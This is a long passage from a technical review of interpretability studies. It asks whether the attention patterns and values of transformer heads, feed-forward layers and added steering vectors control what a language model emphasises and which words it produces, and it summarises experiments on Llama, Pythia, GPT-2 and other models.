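If the outputs of attention heads determine word choice, we need to know what those outputs contain. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied prompts that illustrate a relation through examples, such as "hot" and "cold" for opposites. They used seven relations, each in three formats: English questions, questions in another language, and multiple choice.

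They chose heads in two ways. One method was to scramble the examples in a prompt, replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The summed outputs of the heads with the largest effect form a function vector. The other was to find heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. The summed outputs of these heads form a concept vector. The two methods selected mostly different heads. Their top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models, and their top 100 shared between 6 and 39 heads.

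The researchers then added each vector to the residual stream at the end of an ambiguous prompt, where the first examples were opposites and the later ones were French translations. For "salty", the unsteered Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The vectors for opposites produced these increases, in percentage points:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
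|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French questions | beginnings of French words for "sweet" +31 and +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vectors therefore contain the relation mixed with the language and layout of the examples, and all three affect which words the model produces. When used to change output emphasis, a vector built from head outputs may thus promote a whole class of words, such as French words, that the experimenter never intended. Concept vectors work more consistently across formats, but their effect is usually weaker where the formats match, and they had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors can strengthen an idea already in the prompt but cannot introduce one.

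### Adding a word's meaning to the residual stream

A steering vector need not come from particular heads. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) used clues from a guessing game to build vectors that push a model from one word towards the meaning of another. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they used lists of clues for "bank", such as "money, finance, teller, account", and for "treasury", such as "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The steering vector is the average difference between the model's internal vectors at the end of the two kinds of list. Because the lists share some clues, the difference should mostly reflect what separates the two words.

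They added the vector to the residual stream at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Given the opening "The government moved public reserves to the", the unsteered model continued with "treasury" and the steered model with "bank". For comparison, they made a vector of the same length from the two words' starting token vectors. The comparison vector also led the model to produce "bank", but with the wrong meaning: "bank of the river, away from the rising flood".

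A language model scored the continuations for 15 target nouns as 0 (no shift towards the target), 1 (a partial shift) or 2 (a clear shift). On openings that would normally lead to the source word, the average was 0.66, against 0.21 for the comparison vector. On unrelated openings it was 0.18. The typical effect was therefore specific but modest. Averaging the vectors from five source words raised the score to 0.79, and the combined vector scored 0.59 with source words that were not used to build it.

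Whether the target word was abstract made no obvious difference. The highest score on openings for a single source word was for "negligence" (0.94) and the lowest for "ambiguity" (0.44), both abstract nouns. But each vector targets only one word, while a direction that separates concrete from abstract words would have to shift a whole class of words.

Wang and colleagues changed word choice without directly editing any attention weights, though attention in later layers may still have contributed. However, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studied vectors that steer refusal and found that freezing the attention pattern in every layer changed performance by only 8.83%.

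### Words promoted by feed-forward layers

Attention heads are not the only components that write groups of related words. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, showed earlier that feed-forward layers do so too. A feed-forward layer adds up a large number of fixed vectors $f_n$, learned in training, each multiplied by a coefficient $m_n$ that depends on the text. Before the softmax divides by the total, each term multiplies the probability of a word $w$ by

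$$\exp(m_n\, f_n \cdot u_w)$$

If the coefficient is 2 and the match between $f_n$ and $u_w$ is 0.5, the factor is $e$, or about 2.7. The match is the same for every text, so each vector always favours the same words, and the text determines only how strongly it favours them.

In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, one such vector favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another favoured "which", "whose" and "whom". To find out how common such groups are, Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 30 words that each of 120 vectors favoured most. The students could assign 37% of the words to a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55% and 23%. So the groups are real, but the students could see no pattern in many of the favoured words. Raising the coefficients of 10 vectors in GPT-2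 reduced the toxicity of its text by almost half.

These vectors are one way a feed-forward layer can promote words that did not come from any attended token. The toxicity result shows that an experimenter can also change output emphasis in this layer without directly changing attention.

### The reply that nothing arrives without attention

Defenders of the first view can answer that a value has no effect at a position that does not attend to it. This also limits V-Steer. Multiplying a value by 3.5 greatly increases the influence of an instruction with a weight of 0.1, but an instruction with a weight of 0.001 still has almost no influence through that head.

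Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, describe a case where the answer depends on where a head attends. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a passage arguing for a wrong option. A few heads in the middle layers had most of the effect on the choice, and in Llama-3 the most important was head 24 of layer 17. The vectors at the four options already differ along the directions this head reads, and the head copies that difference almost unchanged. When the researchers passed an option's average vector through the head's value and output matrices, the result pointed in nearly the same direction as the head's actual output for that option (a cosine similarity above 0.99). The head therefore writes whichever option it attends to, and a persuasive passage changes the answer mainly by moving the head's attention.

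This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found that values mattered much more than weights. The results probably differ because the two studies varied different parts of the prompt. Sun and colleagues kept the same four options in both versions, so the passage could change the answer by changing which option the head copied. Jiang and colleagues changed the retrieved text, which changed the information available to copy. The formula for a head's direct effect is consistent with both results.

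The reply is correct about information that has to come from other positions, but it doesn't apply to a feed-forward layer or to a vector that an experimenter adds at the position where the model is writing. It also shows only that attention is necessary, not that attention determines what kind of word the model writes. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, moving the head's attention changed which letter the model wrote, but the model still answered with a letter.

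The colour heads in LLaVA may work similarly. If such a head finds some colour wherever it can attend in a photograph, moving its attention from the sweater to the dog might replace "pink" with "brown" but leave colour words about as common as before. But multiplying the output of such heads by −1 removed most of the colour words.

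## What happens when attention is blocked, replaced or scaled

The three views disagree first about how much a model's behaviour depends on its attention patterns, where a head's pattern is the full set of weights it computes for a text. In the LSTM classifiers of the 2019 debate, very different patterns often gave the same prediction, but those models could largely do without attention. In transformers, researchers have blocked attention between chosen tokens, replaced whole patterns, and scaled the attention paid to part of a prompt. The effects range from almost nothing to complete failure, depending on the task. These results concern input emphasis or general accuracy, and no experiment counted abstract or concrete words.

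### Blocking attention between tokens

Setting the attention score between two positions to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so the later position gets nothing directly from the earlier one. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this method, which they call attention knockout, to study how GPT-2 and a larger model, GPT-J, complete factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly and stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in all heads of several neighbouring layers. They then repeated this at other depths.

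Blocking attention from the last position to the subject reduced the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and these drops peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation ("is owned by") first and about the subject afterwards. General damage to the model would not easily explain why the two drops peak at different depths.

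This is good evidence for the first view, but Geva and colleagues also found that much of the information attention moves to the last position comes from feed-forward layers. In the upper layers, the vector at the subject's last token gave high scores to many related words, such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" for "Iron Man". Early feed-forward layers had added most of this information.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 language models a passage, a question and four answer options, in that order. They stopped the options from attending to the passage but let the last position attend to everything. Average accuracy on four reading tests fell from 69.26% to 42.46%, where guessing would give 25%.

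Some of this drop is probably an artefact. The same models scored 54.54% when the passage came after the options, and about the same with no passage. Blocking therefore made them do worse than removing the passage, so about 12 points of the loss must come from something other than missing information. Their training had not included such a mask, for example, and the softmax would have moved the options' attention onto other tokens. Ok and Lee did not report a comparison with blocking random tokens, which would have helped to measure the artefact.

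Because a causal language model cannot attend to later text, it processes options placed before a passage without any information from the passage. Putting the options first lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average. Unfamiliarity with the format explains little of this drop, since giving the models up to five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models could also repeat the options at least as accurately as when the passage came first, so failure to recall them doesn't explain the drop either. In BERT and similar models, which attend in both directions, the gap between the two orders was 0.02 points.

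Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 points. Putting a passage before the options is therefore a simple way to increase its influence without access to the model's weights. The last position could attend to the passage in either order, but that was evidently not enough. The models seem to do much of the comparison between passage and options at the options' token positions.

Blocking attention can also remove an unwanted influence. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied conversations in which a model answers correctly, the user challenges the answer, and the model often abandons it. They blocked attention to the challenge, and to a scripted reply that followed it, in six middle layers. The share of correct answers abandoned fell from 37% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to 1% in Gemma-2-2b. Blocking attention to the same text in randomly chosen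 sets of six layers left the share at 36%.

The block leaves the model with little more than the unchallenged conversation, which makes the complete recovery less surprising. The finding that six layers were enough is more informative. Blocking the challenge alone, in every layer, lowered the share only from 33% to 30% in Llama and from 36% to 27% in Gemma. The scripted reply often named another option, so the model could still pick up the doubt from that reply.

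### Replacing the patterns of a trained model

Blocking tests one route at a time. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, asked how much a model needs its attention to vary with the text at all. Their method, PAPA, runs a head on many texts and averages its patterns:

$$\bar{a}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} a_{ij}^{(t)}$$

Here $a_{ij}^{(t)}$ is the weight from position $i$ to position $j$ in text $t$, and $N$ is the number of texts. The head uses the average pattern for every input. Its values still come from the actual text, so information moves between tokens, but always in the same proportions.

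They applied this to every head of BERT and five related models, without retraining them, and trained a small classifier on the resulting vectors for each of six tasks. Scores fell by an average of 8% relative to the same models with their own patterns. Replacing half the heads usually made little difference. These are the scores for the smaller version of RoBERTa, where 1 is perfect (the tasks use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful):

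| Task | Own patterns | Average patterns | Each token attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

Finding names requires information from other tokens, as the last column shows, but a fixed mixture supplies nearly all of it. Most average patterns concentrated on the token itself and its neighbours, where the evidence for a name often is. Judging grammar depends more on attention that adapts to the sentence, perhaps because the words that must agree can be almost anywhere in it.

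The 8% figure probably understates how much a language model relies on adaptive attention, because the trained classifier could compensate for some of the damage and the better models lost more performance. Performance also fell much further when the models had to predict missing words. Log perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1 to 1.5 in the BERT-type models, which multiplies perplexity by roughly 2.7 to 4.5. Hassid and colleagues think this happened because the models were specialised in that task, and a model trained on a different task did lose less. Because language models work by predicting words, this result matters more here than the classification scores.

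Gupta and colleagues replaced attention patterns more selectively. They compared a model before and after its last stage of training, which used reinforcement learning. The later version was more easily swayed by a cue, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. In six middle layers, they replaced each version's attention patterns with those the other version produced on the same prompt. Each version kept its own learned matrices and computed its own values.

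In both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the swap moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility. Swapping patterns in 20 random six-layer sets per model always moved it less than 30% of the way. Those sets excluded the layers already known to matter, because two random sets for Tulu in an earlier round had included an important layer and moved it 63% to 74% of the way. The difference in susceptibility between the versions was small, at less than 0.1 in the probability of the cued option.

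This is still some of the best evidence that attention patterns can control input emphasis, because the prompt, the learned matrices and the cue stayed the same. Swapping the values instead of the attention patterns moved only 21% to 38% of the difference. Values mattered more in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, where the text differed.

### Training a model with fixed patterns

A trained model may fail with replaced attention patterns just because the rest of the model was trained with the original ones. A model trained with fixed patterns from the start can adapt to them, so if it still fails at a task, the task probably does need attention that varies with the text. Even if it succeeds, an ordinary model might still use varying attention for that task.

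Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained two variants of a small transformer. In one, the query and key matrices kept their random starting values. Attention still depended on the text because queries and keys are computed from the residual stream. The rest of the model could also learn to write vectors that suited the random matrices. In the other, each layer mixed positions in random proportions that never changed.

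| Task | Standard | Random query and key matrices | Random fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up an item in a list of pairs | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Repeated lookups in a sequence | 100% | 97% | 49% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Log perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

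With fixed attention patterns, the model could add and classify but could not look things up. Lookups need something like an induction head, and a fixed pattern cannot follow an item whose position changes. The model could do lookups with random query and key matrices, so this ability does not depend on training those matrices.

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, found a similar division in larger models, with about 500 million parameters. They computed attention patterns from a single sample text or from random vectors and used the same patterns for every input, though training could still improve them. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of language understanding, where guessing scores 39.9%. It also gives accuracy on LAMBADA, where a model must predict a passage's last word, which usually depends on much earlier text.

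| Source of the attention patterns | Understanding tests | LAMBADA | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current text (standard) | 51.9% | 22.9% | 38.1 |
| A sample text | 50.0% | 1.4% | 79.1 |
| Random vectors | 48.0% | 1.3% | 84.8 |
| The starting vectors of the current tokens | 49.4% | 3.3% | 79.9 |
| Random vectors in half the layers, standard in the rest | 49.8% | 22.0% | 39.3 |
| No exchange between tokens | 40.0% | 0.0% | 993.5 |

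Xue and colleagues report that models with fixed attention patterns keep over 92% of the standard model's accuracy on the understanding tests, but guessing alone would reach 77%. The two fixed versions keep 84% and 68% of the standard model's advantage over guessing. On LAMBADA, they lose almost all of the standard model's accuracy.

The fourth row shows that it is not enough for attention patterns to depend on the words in the text. There, queries and keys came from the starting token vectors, which hold no information about a word's surroundings and so cannot give an induction head the keys it needs. This may explain why the model did hardly better on LAMBADA than the models with fixed patterns, while Dong and colleagues' random matrices, which took the full residual stream as input, worked well.

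Using standard attention in every other layer restored nearly all the lost performance. A model with random attention patterns in every layer except the last, or except the first and last, still did well on most tests but scored zero on LAMBADA. Finding the right word in earlier text seems to require several layers of adaptive attention working together, though not every layer.

### Scaling the attention to a cue

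Blocking and replacing attention show whether it matters. To test whether an experimenter can also turn its effect up and down, Gupta and colleagues multiplied the unnormalised attention weights of the tokens in a cue by $\lambda$, where 0 blocks the cue and 1 changes nothing.

They scaled six middle layers in two models that had not yet been trained as assistants, using about 50 questions for each. The table shows how much the cue raised the probability of the wrong option it named:

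| Model | λ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The effect grew with $\lambda$ at every step in Llama and at every step but the last in OLMo. Reducing attention to the cue below the normal setting changed the answers more than increasing it did. The softmax alone would make the effect level off somewhat as $\lambda$ increases.

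More attention to the cue did not always make it more influential. In a band of lower layers in OLMo, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 4 reduced the cue's effect from 0.35 to 0.22. Scaling a band of higher layers made little or no difference in either model. Scaling only three heads that often attend most to the letter of the cued option hardly changed the effect in Llama (0.19 to 0.17), but raised it in OLMo (0.23 to 0.37). So in Llama, extra attention had little effect in the heads that most visibly attended to the cue, which supports the sceptics' point about reading attention maps.

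In a version of Gemma-2-2b trained as an assistant, Gupta and colleagues scaled attention in every layer at once. The model chose the wrong option 84% of the time when a cue named that option and 14% of the time without a cue. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 reduced the 84% to 31%, removing 75% of the increase caused by the cue. When the cue named the right option, the same setting removed 76% of the accuracy that the cue had added. Scaling attention therefore changed how much the model relied on the user's opinion, whether or not the opinion was correct.

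### What makes such a test reliable

Experimenters often test a single head by ablation, setting its output to zero and measuring what the model loses. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that a coding error can make the results meaningless. A layer concatenates the outputs of its heads, and the output matrix then mixes them. In a program that Huang audited, the hook (the code that intervenes while the model runs) came after this mixing, so zeroing "one head" erased a slice of the combined output of all the heads.

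On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with those from a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Any claim about a particular head therefore depends on where the program intervenes.

Accuracy can also hide the effect of an ablation. GPT-2 small got 0% on Huang's arithmetic problems, so no ablation could reduce its accuracy. It got 99.5% on the copying task, where a model can become much less confident and still give the right answer. The log probability of the right answer can change in both cases. PAPA has a similar problem on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Some models with average attention patterns scored barely above what they would get by always giving the more common answer, so a small drop on that test is weak evidence about attention.

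Huang used half of the copying examples to pick the five heads with the largest effects, then tested those heads on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads matched the drop for the selected five.

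These heads clearly mattered, but it is unclear whether they mattered for copying in particular. Their effect was somewhat larger on copying than on arithmetic, but randomly chosen heads would show a difference at least that large about 8% of the time, and 27% of the time in a larger rerun. Experiments that remove heads thought to process ambiguous words need the same comparison with random heads.

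An ablation that does no damage on ordinary text is weak evidence that an attention pattern is unimportant. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The models could get every training example right either by counting brackets or by checking that they nest properly. Li and colleagues then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar kinds of string fell by only 0.6% on average, but the models' answers changed substantially on strings that distinguish the two rules. The effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated (0.24). The models may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar data and fail elsewhere.

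They also found heads whose attention tracked misplaced brackets. Models with such heads were more likely to apply the nesting rule, but flattening the attention patterns of one common type made the models apply the rule more often, so those patterns had been reducing its use.

The choice of replacement affects what a test measures. An average pattern keeps a head's fixed behavior, such as attending to the previous token, and removes only what varies with the text. A uniform pattern also removes the fixed behavior, including attention to sinks, so it can activate heads that had been doing nothing. Average patterns are therefore a better test of whether attention has to adapt to the text. A cruder replacement can make adaptive attention look more important than it is. In RoBERTa, a simple pattern that fades with distance scored 0.77 on finding names and 0.08 on grammar, compared with 0.89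 and 0.31 for average patterns.

### Which tasks need attention that follows the text

Attention has to adapt to the input when the information a model needs could be anywhere in the text, as in looking up an item in a list, copying a name from earlier in a story and, to a lesser extent, judging grammar. Fixed attention patterns work nearly as well when the useful tokens are always in the same places, or when a rough average of the text is enough. For example, the matching digits of two ten-digit numbers are always the same distance apart, a word's neighbours usually reveal its part of speech, and a review's sentiment is spread over many words.

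This may help explain why attention steering had such large effects on CounterFact, a copying task. It also suggests that steering should have less effect on a task that requires only the gist of a prompt.

It is less clear what these results imply for emphasis in the output. Fixed patterns roughly double perplexity, so attention that adapts to the text clearly helps a model predict words. But perplexity combines all kinds of words in one number. Given a prompt about a court case, a model with fixed patterns might still use legal vocabulary but fail to recall the judge's name, though none of these studies tested this. If so, adaptive attention would matter more for choosing a particular word than for choosing a kind of word.

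## Whether attention patterns govern the processing of meaning

In "She liked the marinated lamb", some attention heads at "lamb" give most of their attention to "marinated", the word that shows the lamb is food. One view is that this attention is part of how the model works out what "lamb" means. Sceptics can reply that it may only accompany that process. To test this, an experimenter has to change the attention pattern, but most experiments on meaning have changed something else.

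These experiments concern input emphasis in the broad sense of how much one part of a prompt influences what the model computes at another part or which answer it gives. None of them measured output emphasis.

### Ambiguous words in the Pythia models

The most direct test is Rivière and Trott's *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025). They used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, because its developers published copies of each model from many points in training.

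The test set has four sentences for each ambiguous noun, two for each meaning, which makes six pairs per noun. In four of the pairs the meanings differ, as in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", and in two they are the same. People had rated how related the two uses of the noun were in each of the 504 pairs, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (the same meaning). The word that settles the meaning always comes just before the noun, which is essential because a Pythia model cannot attend to later words.

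For each pair, Rivière and Trott took the residual stream vectors at the noun in the two sentences, $x$ and $x'$, and computed the cosine distance between them:

$$D = 1 - \frac{x \cdot x'}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert x' \rVert}$$

If a model separates the meanings as people do, the distance should be large where people gave a low rating. Each layer's score is $R^2$, the share of variation in human ratings that a linear regression on these distances explains. In their best layers, the 14M model scored 0.15, the 410M model 0.52 and the 6.9B model, which did best, 0.60. Agreement between human raters was 0.64. The score describes a vector inside the model, so it doesn't show whether the model would then write about cooking or farming.

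To find heads that might be responsible, they measured each head's attention from the noun to the disambiguating word. In the 14M model, which has 24 heads, head 2 of layer 3 gave that word an average weight of 0.76. The attention from this head and from head 1 in the same layer rose at about the same time as the score, between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Changes in the attention of certain heads accounted for up to 77% of the variation in the score over training.

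This is weak evidence of a causal role, because a model learns many things at that stage. In the 14M model, the logarithm of the training step alone explained about 85% of the variation. Rivière and Trott also examined nine other training runs of this model, which started from different random numbers. The models in these runs learned to prefer "wooden beam" to "beam wooden" at around the same time. Attention rose at a similar point in every run, but the most attentive head was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest.

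### What the heads were attending to

A head might attend to "marinated" only because it is the previous word. In the first of three checks for this, Rivière and Trott compared each head's attention to the disambiguating word with its usual attention to the previous token. At the end of training, attention to the disambiguating word was still significantly higher in only one head of the 14M model (head 2 in layer 3) and in 11 heads of the 410M model.

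They then separated the two words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 2 now attended mainly to "of", while head 1 still attended to "friendly". Finally, they used sentences in which a verb or another noun settles the meaning, such as "He swung the bat" and "The pond was drained". In the 14M model, almost entirely different heads attended to the disambiguating word in these sentences, one set for verbs and another for nouns.

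So the two heads in the small model seem to do something narrower than work out meanings in general, and head 2 depends heavily on word position. The 410M model had several heads that attended to the disambiguating word regardless of its position or part of speech. It is still unclear whether any of these heads is specific to ambiguity. A head that links "marinated" to "lamb" may also link "marinated" to "pork", which has only one meaning.

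### Removing the pattern

For the causal test, Rivière and Trott set the query and key matrices of selected heads to zero, which targets the attention pattern. They left the value and output matrices unchanged, so each head still copied information but could no longer use the words to decide where to copy it from. In a second version, they replaced the query and key matrices with those from the first step of training.

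They compared the results with those of doing the same to control heads in the same layers. In the 14M model, the target heads were heads 1 and 2 of layer 3. In the 410M model, they were the six heads with the highest combined score on attention to the disambiguating word, the stress tests and the match with performance over training. The table shows how much more the models lost with the target heads edited than with the control heads edited, averaged over training:

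| Edit and measure | 14M, best layer | 410M, average of layers | 410M, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, loss in $R^2$ | 0.03 | 0.001 | no clear effect |
| Zeros, loss as a share of the intact score | 21 points | 0.7 points | no clear effect |
| First-step matrices, loss in $R^2$ | 0.05 | 0.001 | no clear effect |
| First-step matrices, loss as a share of the intact score | 33 points | 0.4 points | no clear effect |

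In the 14M model, the attention patterns of these heads help to separate the meanings of ambiguous nouns. The control heads make it unlikely that just any disturbance in layer 3 would have had the same effect, although there were only two. In the 410M model, the effect of zeroing was about thirty times smaller.

The small model's result also leaves an important role for the values. The two sentences about lamb are identical up to the disambiguating word, so the model computes identical vectors for "She liked the" in both. If a head gives "marinated" and "friendly" the same weight $a$, and we ignore the small part it takes from "lamb" itself, the difference between its outputs in the two sentences is

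$$o - o' = a\,(v_{\text{marinated}} - v_{\text{friendly}})\,W_O$$

If the weight falls from 0.76 to 0.20, only about a quarter of this difference reaches "lamb", but the difference itself depends on the values. This result therefore supports the first view without contradicting the third.

### What the zeros leave in place

Zeroing two matrices makes attention uniform only if all the scores at a position are then equal, and many models add a learned constant, called a bias, to every query and key. Rivière and Trott describe overwriting the matrices but do not say what they did with the biases.

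Pythia models use the code described in Hugging Face's *GPT-NeoX* documentation. By default, this code includes biases for the queries and keys, and encodes each token's position by rotating a quarter of the numbers in its query and key by an angle that depends on that position.

If the biases remained, every query would equal one fixed vector $b_Q$ before the rotation, and every key another, $b_K$. The score would then be

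$$s_{ij} = \frac{c + f(i - j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $c$ comes from the numbers that are not rotated and is the same for every pair of positions. The softmax cancels it. The second term, $f$, comes from the rotated numbers and depends only on the distance between the two positions. The head would ignore what the words are but could still favour nearby tokens.

This matters because the disambiguating word is always next to the noun. Suppose "She liked the marinated lamb" is five tokens long. With uniform attention, the attention weight from "lamb" to "marinated" would be 0.20. If the remaining term made the previous token's score higher than the others by 1, the weight would be 0.40. The edit would then remove much less of the original pattern than it seems to.

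The finding for the 14M model does not depend on this, since the score could not have fallen if the edit had left the pattern intact. If some attention to the previous token survived, the pattern may contribute more than 21 points. The near-zero effect in the 410M model is harder to interpret. Measuring how much the edited heads still attended to the disambiguating word would show whether the edit worked as intended.

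### Redundancy or irrelevance

If the edit did remove the patterns in the 410M model, the effect may have been small because other heads do the same work, or because these heads attend to the disambiguating word without contributing much to the meaning of the noun.

Rivière and Trott favour redundancy as the explanation. The 410M model has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the 14M model. If the information needed to interpret "lamb" is split equally between two heads, losing one removes half of it, but if it is split equally among thirty, losing one removes only about 3%.

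The location of the effect also fits redundancy. All six target heads are in the first six of the model's 24 layers. Editing them had its clearest effect in the first twelve layers, and by the last layers it did no more damage than editing the control heads, as we would expect if later heads attend to "marinated" again and make up for the loss. The 14M model had less chance to recover, because its best layer was the one Rivière and Trott had edited. So part of the difference between the models may come from where the researchers measured the damage.

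However, Rivière and Trott acknowledge that the six heads, chosen for their robust attention, may not be the ones that matter most for the original sentences. Three of the five measures in the combined score they used to choose the heads came from the altered sentences, such as those with "sort of", but human ratings exist only for the original sentences.

More attention to the disambiguating word does not always go with better disambiguation. A later paper by the same researchers, *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (Trott and Rivière, 2026), compared BERT and similar models, 24 in total, on English and Spanish sentences. For each layer, they took the largest attention weight that any head gave the disambiguating word. After they accounted for other differences between the models, such as how many tokens each model split a word into, more attention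 went with worse scores.

The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that better models may spread the work over more heads, so that no single weight is very large, or that the largest weight in a layer is a poor measure. The first explanation is a form of redundancy. But the study did not change any attention patterns, so it can't rule out that attention to the disambiguating word matters less than they expected.

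The amount of redundancy may also depend on a model's design. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) located the components responsible for three abilities, including factual recall, in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. These components were far more concentrated in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia models of similar size, and in Qwen2.5 models above a certain size, factual recall depended on a single bottleneck. Each head in Pythia has its own keys and values, whereas several heads share them in Qwen2.5. The two families differ in other ways too, so sharing keys and values may not be the only cause. Still, many current models share them, and removing one head might do more damage in them than it did in Pythia-410M.

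Removing heads together would help distinguish redundancy from irrelevance. If the heads are redundant, performance should eventually drop sharply as more are removed, because no substitutes remain. If they are irrelevant, removing even all of them should do little more damage than removing control heads. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) takes a related approach with Llama 3 models, learning an adjustable gate for each head and classifying heads as helping with a task, interfering with it or irrelevant to it. Interference complicates joint tests, because removing a helpful head and a harmful one together could leave the score unchanged.

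For Pythia-410M, redundancy explains more of the evidence than irrelevance does, mainly because the damage was detectable in the early layers and then disappeared. But without a test on larger groups of heads, this explanation is plausible but not established.

### Relations that hold across different words

Another line of research looks for attention heads that handle "abstract" information, meaning relations that stay the same whichever words fill them, not abstract vocabulary. For example, "lamb desk lamb" and "justice stone justice" both follow the pattern ABA, although only the second contains an abstract noun. A head that detects this pattern treats the two alike, so finding one does not explain why a model writes "justice" rather than "bicycles".

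In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) used "abstract concepts" mainly to mean grammar. They trained a model called T5 to translate between artificial languages and then gave it a similar task with the same grammar but different words. Its accuracy on new kinds of sentence was 71.9%, compared with 18.7% without the first stage of training and 16.0% when the first stage used a different grammar. The model must therefore have learned something about the grammar that did not depend on particular words.

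They then removed each of T5's 432 heads in turn. Only about a dozen mattered much more for the new kinds of sentence than for the kinds T5 had trained on, and most of these were in the middle layers. Because this test removed each head's entire contribution, it does not show whether the attention patterns or the values were responsible.

### Symbol abstraction heads

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) showed Llama3-70B two complete examples of a rule, either ABA or ABB, made from random words, followed by an unfinished third. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time.

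They propose that the model does this in three stages. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads identify which role (A or B) each word plays. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the word that fills this role in the unfinished example and copy it.

To find the first kind of head, they compared prompts such as "lamb desk lamb" (ABA) and "desk lamb lamb" (ABB). The third word is the same in both, but it plays role A in the first and role B in the second. They copied a head's output at the third word from one prompt into the other and measured how far the model moved towards the answer that the other rule would give. If $L(y)$ is the logit of the original answer, $L(y')$ that of the other rule's answer, and $L^{*}$ marks the logits after copying, the score is

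$$\big(L^{*}(y') - L^{*}(y)\big) - \big(L(y') - L(y)\big)$$

Fairly few heads had a high score. These heads attended from the third word to its earlier copy, which was the first word in the ABA prompts and the second in the ABB prompts.

The proposed explanation gives the attention pattern a central role. Yang and colleagues think the values in these heads mostly represent a word's position in the example and not its identity. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the values for the first and second positions, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ the weights on them, the head output is roughly

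$$o = (a_1 p_1 + a_2 p_2)\,W_O$$

Attending to the first position then writes role A, and attending to the second writes role B. If this is correct, the values are the same in both prompts, and the attention pattern contains all the information about the rule. The "marinated lamb" case is the reverse, because a head can attend to the same position in both sentences and only the values need to differ.

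Yang and colleagues did not test this part of the explanation directly. They observed the attention patterns but changed only the head outputs, which depend on both patterns and values. They also found that the outputs kept some information about which word was involved, so the values may not represent position alone. Copying only the attention weights from one prompt to the other would settle the question, because the model should switch to the other rule if the explanation is right.

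They also removed heads in growing groups, starting with the highest scores. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero for all three kinds of head. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. So a large model can depend heavily on a fairly small set of heads, at least for this task. But this test also changed the heads' outputs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of their attention patterns.

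### The same signs without attention

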